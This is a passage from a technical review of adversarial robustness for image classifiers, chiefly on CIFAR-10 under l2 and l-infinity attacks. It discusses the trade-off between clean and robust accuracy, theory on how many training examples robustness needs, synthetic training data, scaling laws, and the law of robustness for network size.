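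### Training methods that try to keep clean accuracy

Some researchers blame the loss of clean accuracy on training with attacks that are stronger than necessary. Such an attack may push an image far past the decision boundary, and training on that image can move the boundary further than robustness at the attack radius requires. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) tries to avoid this by training on weaker attacks.

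SCORE, short for self-consistent robust error, changes the target instead. Standard adversarial training trains the network to predict the original label everywhere in the ball. SCORE trains it to match the correct class probabilities at the perturbed image, which may differ from those at the original. In the example with stripes, the classifier that follows the stripes has a robust error of 100% under the usual definition but 0% under this one. Redefining the error removes part of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't raise the robust accuracy that benchmarks measure.

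In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with their own, called Generalist. Generalist trains several copies of a network separately, for example one on clean images, one on l-infinity attacks and one on l2 attacks, and keeps a running average of their weights. From epoch 75 of 120, all the copies restart from this average every five epochs. The average is the finished network, which is no larger than a single copy.

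The table gives results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The first four methods trained against l-infinity attacks.

| Method | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, radius 8/255 | l2, radius 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 87.88% | 40.32% | 58.01% |
| FAT | 87.72% | 43.14% | 55.83% |
| SCORE | 87.72% | 32.70% | 55.65% |
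| Generalist, clean and l-infinity | 89.09% | 46.07% | 58.11% |
| Generalist, l-infinity and l2 | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% |
| Generalist, all three | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% |

FAT and SCORE gained more than three points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training but lost robustness under both the l2 and l-infinity norms. Generalist, trained on clean images and l-infinity attacks, improved all three scores, so plain adversarial training had not reached the limit of such a network. On ImageNet, at the small l2 radius of 64/255, the version of Generalist with three copies raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.38% and its l2 robust accuracy from 57.30% to 58.94%.

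The comparison is less convincing as evidence about l2 training because none of its networks were trained on l2 attacks alone. In Croce and Hein's experiments, described earlier, an 18-layer ResNet trained only on l2 attacks reached 88.9% clean accuracy and 68.7% robust accuracy at radius 0.5, both higher than the three-copy Generalist's.

Some of the other baselines also look weak. Wang and colleagues report 72.68% clean and 55.70% l2 robust accuracy for E-AT, which trains on l1 and l-infinity attacks, but Croce and Hein reported 81.9% and 66.4% on the same type of network. Part of Generalist's advantage may also come from weight averaging, which is built into the method and often improves both clean and robust accuracy on its own.

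### Clean and robust accuracy on the benchmarks

How much clean accuracy a classifier loses by becoming more robust also depends on the dataset. With l-infinity attacks on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the TRADES weight from 0.1 to 5, which increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. The same change on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, both clean and robust accuracy rose when $\beta$ went from 1 to 3.

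The l2 record on CIFAR-10 shows the same thing over a longer period. Between September 2019 and February 2023, the record robust accuracy rose by almost 16 points, and the record holder's clean accuracy rose by almost five. Better recipes and more training images improved both. A fixed recipe may still involve a trade-off, since changing $\beta$ or the training radius only shifts the balance between the two scores.

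The record network's clean accuracy is 95.54%, slightly higher than that of the ordinary network on the same list. This doesn't show that robustness leaves clean accuracy intact, because the ordinary network didn't train on the record network's 50 million synthetic images. With the same images and architecture, ordinary training might well exceed 95.54%, and the difference would be the clean accuracy lost by training for robustness with this recipe. That loss is at most 4.46 points, because clean accuracy can't exceed 100%.

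Even a strict trade-off between clean and robust accuracy wouldn't explain why robust accuracy has stalled. The leaderboard ranks networks by robust accuracy, so researchers are free to give up as much clean accuracy as the trade-off requires. In the two-feature example, robust accuracy stops at 72.5% because the attacker can erase one feature and weaken the other, and that limit stays the same however much clean accuracy the classifier gives up.

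A trade-off could lower the record robust accuracy only if training put too much weight on clean accuracy. The TRADES loss includes a clean term, which might lead a network to keep some fragile features. If this were limiting robust accuracy, a larger $\beta$ should help, but going beyond $\beta=5$ didn't help in the l-infinity tests behind the record recipe, described earlier.

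## Is the shortfall caused by too little training data?

An ordinary network trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images classifies about 94% of new images correctly, so the training set is large enough for good clean accuracy. An adversarially trained network can classify the same training images correctly under attack and still fail on new ones. One explanation is that learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one.

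### A Gaussian model in which robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that this happens in the two-class Gaussian model described earlier, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. In their version, $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are about 1 in size, and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

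A single labelled example is enough for a good classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and uses the result as the weights $w$. These weights are $\mu$ plus noise of length about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The noise is longer than $\mu$ itself, but in high dimension it is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ and does limited harm. The distance from each class mean to the decision boundary is about

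$$\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

With $d=3072$ and $\sigma=4.7$, the distance is 11.5, or about two and a half standard deviations, so the classifier gets about 99% of new examples right.

Under l-infinity attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, one example is no longer enough. Schmidt and colleagues show that a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ gives 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, the examples don't contain enough information about $\mu$, so every learning rule, whatever network or training method it uses, has an expected robust accuracy of at most about 50%, the level of guessing.

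The data requirement also depends on the shape of the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second model in which every feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, loosely like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs only one, since a small perturbation can't change the rounded value. (The same is true under l2 attacks of radius below 1.)

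Their experiments, which also used l-infinity attacks, are consistent with this contrast. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network correctly classified almost all training images under attack, but only 47% of test images.

### The same model under l2 attacks

Schmidt and colleagues left the l2 case to future research. Prach and Lampert note that Bhagoji and colleagues, and Dan, Wei and Ravikumar in 2020, extended the Gaussian analysis to other norms. The l2 case follows from the formula for the best robust accuracy when the means are known.

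Suppose the coordinates of $\mu$ are themselves random, with standard deviation 1. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\mu$ has length about

$$m_n=\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}},$$

and the remaining uncertainty about $\mu$ acts like a little extra noise, which raises the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma_n^2=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n+\sigma^2}\right)$. From the learner's point of view, new examples therefore come from two Gaussian classes with known means of length $m_n$. No learning rule can have a higher average robust accuracy than $\Phi\big((m_n-\varepsilon)/\sigma_n\big)$, or 50% if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $m_n$.

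With $d=3072$ and $\sigma=4.7$ again, the limits are roughly these:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 0.5 | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 27.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 50% |
| 7 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 75% |
| 22 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% |

The radius of 27.7 is half the length of $\mu$. At a radius that large, the number of examples needed grows like $\sqrt d$. The same is true for l-infinity, where the l2 length of the full perturbation, $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, also grows with the dimension. At a fixed l2 radius of 0.5, robustness requires almost no extra examples.

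The Gaussian model therefore gives little reason to expect a shortage of data at the CIFAR-10 benchmark radius, since images from different classes are typically 8 or more apart in l2 distance. But the model's noise is equally large in every direction, which isn't true of photographs.

### Perfect robustness in training and none on new data

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, studied l2 attacks on linear regression, where the correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They proved that when the dimension is far larger than the number of examples, adversarial training can drive the training loss under attack towards zero while the loss on new data stays as high as that of a model that always outputs zero. They proved the same for two-layer networks under restrictive assumptions.

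One simulation has 20 training examples with 1,000 features each. Ten of the true weights are 1 and the rest are 0, and the noise has variance 1, so the outputs have variance 11. With so many features, very small weights can fit all 20 outputs exactly. The l2 norm of the fitted weight vector is only about 0.47, so an attacker with radius 0.1 can shift a prediction by at most 0.047, which adds about 0.002 to the squared error on a training example. But with weights this small, predictions on new inputs stay close to 0, and their squared error is about 11.

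In this setting, robustness on the training set is almost automatic and means very little. The model fails on new inputs even without an attacker, so the result doesn't show that robust learning takes more data than ordinary learning. CIFAR-10 is also outside this regime, since it has 16 times as many training images as each image has pixel values. Xing and colleagues also proved that adversarial training, with a slightly smoothed attack, reaches the lowest possible loss when the number of examples grows sufficiently faster than the square of the dimension. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet that condition either, because the square of its dimension, 3,072, is about 9.4 million, far more than its number of training images.

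One proposed remedy for scarce data is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which favours models that use few features. On CIFAR-10 at l2 radius 0.5, the penalty raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 61.8% to 63.1% and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.6%. Both robust scores are well below the 69% that an 18-layer network reaches with early stopping, so the gain may not carry over to better training methods.

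### A problem where robust learning needs exponentially many examples

Prach and Lampert construct a much more extreme l2 problem, in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is trivial to learn, but learning a robust one requires an enormous training set.

Given a training set of size $n$, they choose the dimension $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$. Each example has $d-1$ large features, which are $+1$ or $-1$ at random. A fixed function $\phi$ assigns a label to every combination of these features. The last feature is a tiny copy of the label:

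$$x_d=\delta\,\phi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}),\qquad y=\phi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}).$$

The function $\phi$ can be any at all, and the learner doesn't know which one it is. The proof has three parts.

1. A robust classifier exists. It rounds each large feature back to $+1$ or $-1$ and applies $\phi$. A perturbation shorter than 1 can't change the sign of any large feature, so the classifier never makes a mistake.
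2. An accurate classifier is easy to find. It reads off the sign of $x_d$ and is right on every clean example, whatever $\phi$ is.
3. Every learner fails under attack. The attacker sets $x_d$ to zero with a perturbation of length $\delta$, so the learner has only the large features to go on. If their combination occurred in the training set, the learner may remember the label. If it didn't, both labels are equally likely, because $\phi$ could be any function.

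The large features have $2^{d-1}$ combinations, and $n$ examples cover at most $n$ of them. The average error under attack is therefore at least

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right)=\frac12-\frac{n}{2^d}.$$

The choice of $d$ makes $2^d$ at least $128n$, so the error is at least 49.2% and the average robust accuracy is below 51%. With 50,000 examples, $d$ is 23 and the training set covers at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations.

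This is an average over all possible functions $\phi$, and almost all of them have no pattern, so knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the labels of its neighbours. If $\phi$ copied one of the 22 large features, a learner that looked for such simple rules would need only a handful of examples. The labelling of photographs is closer to a patterned function than to a random one, since ordinary networks generalise well and people can recognise new objects robustly. The theorem therefore shows that a large gap between clean and robust learning is possible under l2, but we can't use it to work out how large the gap is for CIFAR-10.

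Prach and Lampert also prove that under l-infinity attacks, a number of examples exponential in the input dimension $d$ is always enough. If a robust classifier with radius $\delta$ exists and all features lie between 0 and 1, then $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples give 99% robust accuracy at half that radius. The learner copies the label of the nearest training example. For $\delta=0.1$ and CIFAR-10, where $d=3072$, the guarantee requires $37\times10^{3072}$ images, so it is of no practical use. The requirement for l2 may be even larger.

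### Certified l2 accuracy and the size of the training set

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST to see how much the amount of training data matters for real images. They measured certified accuracy at l2 radius 36/255. They trained for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets, so every network had the same amount of computation.

On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, up to about 62% with all 50,000 images. The results across the three datasets form an S-shaped curve. With very little data, the networks stay near chance, as on CIFAR-100. Certified accuracy then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images and levels off near 100%, as on MNIST.

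More computation on a fixed training set helped much less, and the benefit shrank with each increase. After long enough training, a convolutional network, whose layers apply the same local filters across the whole image, did about as well as a plain fully connected network. This is odd because convolution greatly improves clean accuracy.

Prach and Lampert tentatively explain the logarithm by supposing that a classifier's answer on a test image depends mostly on the nearest training images. They estimate that the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/28}$, as if CIFAR-10 had an intrinsic dimension of about 28. Halving the distance would then take about 270 million ($2^{28}$) times as many images. Copying the nearest neighbour's label would be quite robust at a distance of about 1, but reaching that distance would take at least $10^{31}$ images. A network can generalise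 better than a nearest-neighbour rule, so this number is not a limit for all classifiers.

The rise continues beyond 50,000 images if synthetic ones are added, but less steeply. Prach and Lampert used up to a million images from the collection used to set the l2 record, and the gains of their 1-Lipschitz networks eventually faded when network size was fixed. The best 1-Lipschitz network they cite, trained on a million synthetic images with a more careful recipe, has 78.1% certified accuracy. If accuracy had kept rising by five points per doubling, going from 50,000 images to a million would have raised it from 62% to about 84%.

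### Useful directions too small for a robust classifier

The hypercube problem is hard because the easy clue is tiny. Prach and Lampert looked for such clues in CIFAR-10 with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on for all 3,072 components. They then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on images that kept only some of these components.

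| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified training accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

When images retain only 2% of the variance, an ordinary network still classifies 85% of test images correctly, but the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than chance even on its training images. The last 1,024 components contain just 0.02% of the variance, and a network can still reach 39% clean accuracy from them. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so this part of an image has an l2 length of about 0.2, and an attacker with radius 0.5 can usually erase it.

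The dataset in the fourth row imitates the hypercube problem. A network can fit the training images using the large features, but it then generalises poorly. The small features generalise well but are easily disrupted by an attack, and features of intermediate size have been removed. Ordinary training succeeds on this dataset, but robust training mostly fails.

Full CIFAR-10 resembles this construction less closely than Prach and Lampert suggest. The first 512 components alone give 91% clean accuracy, so the information in the smaller ones is largely redundant. Dropping the smaller ones lowers the 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy by only one point. If small directions limit robust learning, most of the limitation must come from the first 512 components, some of which are also quite small.

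### Networks that fit the training images at twice the benchmark radius

For l2, Prach and Lampert provide the clearest example of a large gap between training and test accuracy. They trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without random shifts or other data augmentation, and raised the loss's target margin to $\sqrt2$, which certifies a radius of 1.

The fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at radius 1. Gradient descent can therefore find a network that is robust on 50,000 images at twice the benchmark radius, so the underfitting that Dai and colleagues observed at radius 1 and above can't be due to the radius alone. Both networks did much worse on test images than on training images at every radius.

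The design of 1-Lipschitz networks doesn't prevent generalisation either. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with a loss that divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant $t$. At $t=0$, the size of the scores doesn't matter, so the loss doesn't reward large margins. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. With $t=0.1$, the same architecture reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. So far, it has generalised well only without robustness, although it can be robust on its training images.

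### Training on more images

If too little data causes the shortfall, extra images should help even without reliable labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to add outside images labelled by an ordinary network. This can work in the Gaussian model because clean classification is easy, so the labels are mostly right, and robust classification mainly needs more inputs. For example, a classifier trained on one labelled example would label 21 more with about 99% accuracy, and at the large radius all 22 would be almost as useful as 22 examples with true labels.

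The six-point advantage of the l2 network with added photographs in October 2020 fits this account. Synthetic images have since brought larger gains. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports four l2 networks at radius 128/255:

| Network | Synthetic images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 93.76% | 79.98% |
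| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 95.16% | 83.63% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 94.47% | 81.16% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 95.54% | 84.86% |

Going from 1 million to 50 million images, with longer training and larger batches, added about 3.7 points for both networks. The larger network has more than seven times as many weights but is only 1.2 points better under both training setups. The number of images and the length of training together made about three times as much difference as network size. The l2 runs can't separate the effect of more images from that of longer training, since both changed together.

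The paper's separate tests all use l-infinity attacks at radius 8/255. One of them varied only the number of synthetic images for a WideResNet-28-10 that trained for 400 epochs:

| Synthetic images (l-infinity) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
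| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images, and further images improve robust accuracy only a little. But a run of 400 epochs processes only about 15 million synthetic images, counting repeats, so most of a collection of 50 million goes unused. Robust accuracy therefore levels off at the largest dataset sizes in the table partly because of the length of the run.

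With 20 million synthetic images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised l-infinity robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without synthetic images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%. Much of the benefit of a large collection may therefore come from letting the network train longer without memorising the images. The 3.7-point gain under l2 probably has a similar cause, although four runs can't confirm this.

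### Why images from the same 50,000 photographs can help

It seems strange that synthetic images help, because the diffusion model that generates them learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. It has no information about cats or ships that the classifier couldn't have obtained from the same photographs.

Whether synthetic data helps depends on how well the classifier already uses the real data. In the Gaussian model, suppose someone estimates the class means from 22 examples and then generates a million new examples around those estimates. A learner that averages its examples would recover the same estimates and gain nothing. A flexible network trained on only the 22 examples might memorise them and draw an erratic boundary, but with the million examples it would have to learn a boundary that fits two round clouds. The network would benefit because the new examples were generated by assuming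 a shape for the classes, and it had no such assumption built in.

A diffusion model builds in assumptions about photographs in a similar way. It can produce plausible images between and around the real ones, and enough of them to make memorising hard. Several l-infinity results support this account:

- A network trained only on a million synthetic images was more robust than one trained only on the 50,000 real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 71.7% with 300 million synthetic images and no real ones.
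- Even poor images helped. Researchers measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. A million images with an FID of 35.5 gave 57.78% robust accuracy, compared with 54.37% without synthetic images. Images with an FID of 1.8 gave 63.35%.
- Quality can replace quantity. A WideResNet-28-10 with a million images from a newer diffusion model matched an earlier one with 100 million images from an older model, at 63.35% and 63.38%.
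- Conventional ways to vary the images added nothing once the network had synthetic ones. Hiding parts of images, pasting them together or changing their colours all gave slightly lower robust accuracy than the usual shifts and mirroring.

New photographs still improve robust accuracy more than synthetic images generated from the original training set. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, synthetic images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks from 21.56% to 23.40%, while images from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. For l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the March 2021 recipe had 1.9 points higher robust accuracy with outside photographs than with synthetic images. So the shortage comes partly from how networks use the data they have and partly from a real lack of information about the classes.

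### A scaling law for l-infinity robustness

How far could more images take robust accuracy? Bartoldson and colleagues estimated this for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks at radius 8/255. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the test loss under attack:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}.$$

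$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID of those images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. The fitted constants are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\epsilon=0.16$, where $\epsilon$ is an exponent, not an attack radius. The formula predicted the loss well for two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

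They convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, $1.2575-0.7496L$. For a network the size of the l2 record holder, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.82, the formula gives a loss of 0.737 and a robust accuracy of about 70.5%. The missing 29.5 points break down as follows:

| Part of the loss (l-infinity) | Value | Points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remains even with perfect images | 0.480 | 10.2 |
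| Added by imperfect images | 0.087 | 6.5 |
| Limited number of images | 0.107 | 8.0 |
| Limited network size | 0.064 | 4.8 |

The number and quality of the images account for about half of the shortfall. Doubling the number of images lowers the second term by 15%, which adds only about 1.2 points here. With 100 million perfect images, robust accuracy would rise by about 3.8 points, less than the 6.5 points in the table, because $\zeta$ is negative, which means that having a limited number of images lowers accuracy more when the images are better.

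Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to show that the earlier l-infinity recipe used too large a network for its training set. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights trained on more images beat the earlier 267-million-weight network by about one point.

With unlimited weights and perfect images, the loss would fall to 0.48 and robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy on attacked images. With the best images they had, which have an FID of 1.65, robust accuracy would level off at about 84%. They estimate that even with perfect images, reaching the human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. According to the formula, that much computation is best used to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images.

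These predictions extend far beyond the experiments, since the largest training run took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. Small changes in the fit also change the predicted plateau. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues tried has a final loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a plateau of about 87% on the same straight line.

The constants in the l-infinity formula don't apply to l2, where the record of 84.97% is already above the 84% that the formula allows for images of today's quality. Prach and Lampert's l2 experiments also show robustness rising slowly with the logarithm of the training set's size, but they measure certified accuracy at radius 36/255, so they don't give a ceiling for adversarial training at radius 0.5.

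## Are networks too small, or does training find the wrong solutions?

The optimal robust loss for CIFAR-10 is the lowest loss that any function could achieve. A fixed network architecture can represent only some functions, so, as Dai and colleagues point out, the lowest loss it can achieve may be higher. Even if an architecture can represent a robust classifier, training may not find it.

Existing networks are large enough to fit the training images, since one of Prach and Lampert's networks fitted nearly all of them at twice the benchmark radius. Size can therefore be the limit only if robustness on new images requires a larger network.

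### The law of robustness

A function with $n$ adjustable parameters can usually pass through $n$ data points. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that passing through them smoothly can take about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. The paper measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant in l2 distance.

Suppose the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$ and contain some noise, so that even the best possible prediction has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2>0$. Take any class of functions with $p$ parameters of reasonable size. With high probability, every function $f$ in the class whose training error is at least $\eta$ below the noise level satisfies

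$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound covers every function in the class, so no training method can get round it. Training a huge network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't help either, unless the first network is exponentially large.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and some other high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function has almost the same value on nearly all inputs. The argument below is for labels that are coin flips.

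1. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant, so it can't output both $+1$ and $-1$ often. One of the two outputs has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. The probability that this function fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$.
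4. This probability is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

A simple construction shows that $nd$ parameters are also enough. If the inputs are at least 1 apart, a function can have a separate smooth bump at each one, with the label as its height. Storing the positions and heights takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, and the slopes stay moderate regardless of the number of bumps.

The noise is essential to the theorem. Without it, a small and smooth function might already predict every label correctly.

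### What the law gives for CIFAR-10

The network with the record l2 robust accuracy, a WideResNet-70-16, has 267 million weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. With 50 million synthetic images, $nd$ is about 154 billion.

| Network | Weights | $\sqrt{nd/p}$, 50,000 images | $\sqrt{nd/p}$, 50 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 2.1 | 65 |
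| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 0.76 | 24 |

The larger network would need 267 billion weights, a thousand times as many as it has, to bring the figure for 50 million images back down to 0.76.

These Lipschitz constants apply to data scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1, not to raw pixel distances. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image lies about 14 from the average image. Dividing by 14 converts a constant of 24 to about 1.7 in pixel units. If a score is $+1$ at an image and its slope never exceeds 1.7, the score stays positive within a distance of 0.58. Taken literally, the law therefore doesn't rule out robustness at radius 0.5, even for a network that fits all 50 million images.

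It shouldn't be taken literally, because several of the missing factors are large:

- **Constants.** In the version of the theorem for a finite class of functions, Bubeck and Sellke write the constants out, and the bound has a factor of about 1/100 in front.
- **Noise.** If 2% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, $\sigma$ is 0.28. For a perfect fit, $\eta/\sigma$ is also 0.28, and 24 becomes 6.7.
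- **Ten classes.** The original theorem covers functions with a single output. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that with $K$ outputs the l2 bound falls by at most a factor of $\sqrt K$, which is about 3.2 for CIFAR-10.
- **Effective dimension.** Photographs don't vary freely in 3,072 directions. With Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 dimensions, 24 becomes 2.3. But Bubeck and Sellke warn that data spread over a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions, so the right value of $d$ is unclear.

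The assumption of isoperimetry may also fail. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that about $n$ parameters, instead of $nd$, may be enough for a smooth fit on a general distribution. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives a bound for arbitrary distributions that grows like $n^{1/d}$. For 50 million images and 3,072 dimensions, this is 1.006, which is practically no restriction.

Most importantly, the law applies only to a network that fits its training labels so closely that it memorises some of their noise. The record network trains on each synthetic image less than twice, so it can hardly memorise the noise in 50 million labels. The figure of 24 therefore probably doesn't apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could avoid the need for a large network, and cite experiments by Rice and colleagues in support.

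The law also says nothing directly about robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke call the link between the two an open problem, and More and colleagues have worked out part of it for l2 attacks. If a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a mean squared training error of $R$ on clean images, its robust loss on new data exceeds its robust loss on the training data by at least

$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

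With 2% wrong labels, a perfect fit and $L=0.2$, the gap at radius 0.5 is at least $0.078-0.010=0.068$. But this gap comes from label noise that nobody could predict even without an attacker, so it doesn't show how many of the record network's errors a larger network would avoid.

Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In the l-infinity experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Under the law, a robust network would need between 1 and 10 million parameters if handwritten digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a good robust network would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers were training for robustness at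 the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

### What larger networks have gained under l2 attacks

The benchmark results show the effect of size more directly. With the synthetic-data recipe of March 2021, going from an 18-layer network with 11 million weights to a network with 36 million raised l2 robust accuracy by 2.9 points, or about 1.7 points per doubling of the number of weights. A further increase to 267 million weights added 1.6 points, or less than 0.6 per doubling. With the record recipe, the same increase added 1.3 points, or about 0.45 per doubling.

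At that last rate, a network a thousand times larger than the record holder would gain about 4.5 points and reach roughly 89%. But the gains have been shrinking, so this estimate is probably too optimistic unless the training data grows too. Under the l-infinity scaling law described earlier, network size similarly accounts for less than five of the missing 30 points.

The comparison also shows that robust accuracy is only loosely related to the law of robustness's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. With 50 million images, that bound is 2.7 times higher for the WideResNet-28-10 than for the WideResNet-70-16, yet their robust accuracies differ by only 1.3 points.

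The larger networks in these comparisons are both deeper and wider, so size and architecture change together. The best evidence on architecture alone comes from Prach and Lampert, who found that, after long training, a fully connected network had about the same certified accuracy as a convolutional one at the smaller radius of 36/255. Switching from one familiar architecture to another may therefore matter less for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

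### Problems that need exponentially large networks

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove a much stronger result about network size in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They compare the size needed to be robust on $N$ training images with the size needed to be robust on the whole distribution.

A network with about $Nd$ parameters, ignoring logarithms, can robustly fit $N$ training images of dimension $d$ if the classes are far enough apart for the attack radius. Fitting some datasets robustly takes at least about $\sqrt{Nd}$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, these two figures are about 154 million and 12,000. For some problems, every network has a substantial robust error on the whole distribution unless its size grows exponentially with $d$. The results for the training images and for the whole distribution both hold for l2 and l-infinity attacks.

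The hard problems resemble Prach and Lampert's hypercube problem, except that the inputs lie on a grid with $K$ values in each of $d-1$ coordinates. An arbitrary function $\phi$ again labels the grid points. A simple linear classifier can read the label from the last coordinate, but once an attacker erases that information, the network has to compute $\phi$ from the other coordinates.

There are $K^{d-1}$ grid points and $2^{K^{d-1}}$ possible functions $\phi$. A network with $M$ weights can label these points in only a limited number of ways. Li and colleagues bound this number using the network's VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, which grows only polynomially with $M$. The network must therefore be exponentially large to represent most of the labels for every $\phi$. More data wouldn't help a smaller network, because for some $\phi$ no choice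 of weights would get most of the labels right.

For classes that are $2\epsilon$ apart, the required size is at least about

$$(2\epsilon)^{-(d-1)/6},$$

and the attack radius is slightly smaller than $\epsilon$. With $d=3072$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is more than $10^{350}$ weights. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the formula gives 1 and the guarantee disappears. This doesn't make the benchmark radius safe, because the same counting argument works on corners of the unit cube. Corners that differ in at least four coordinates are at least 2 apart in l2 distance, and there are still exponentially many of them.

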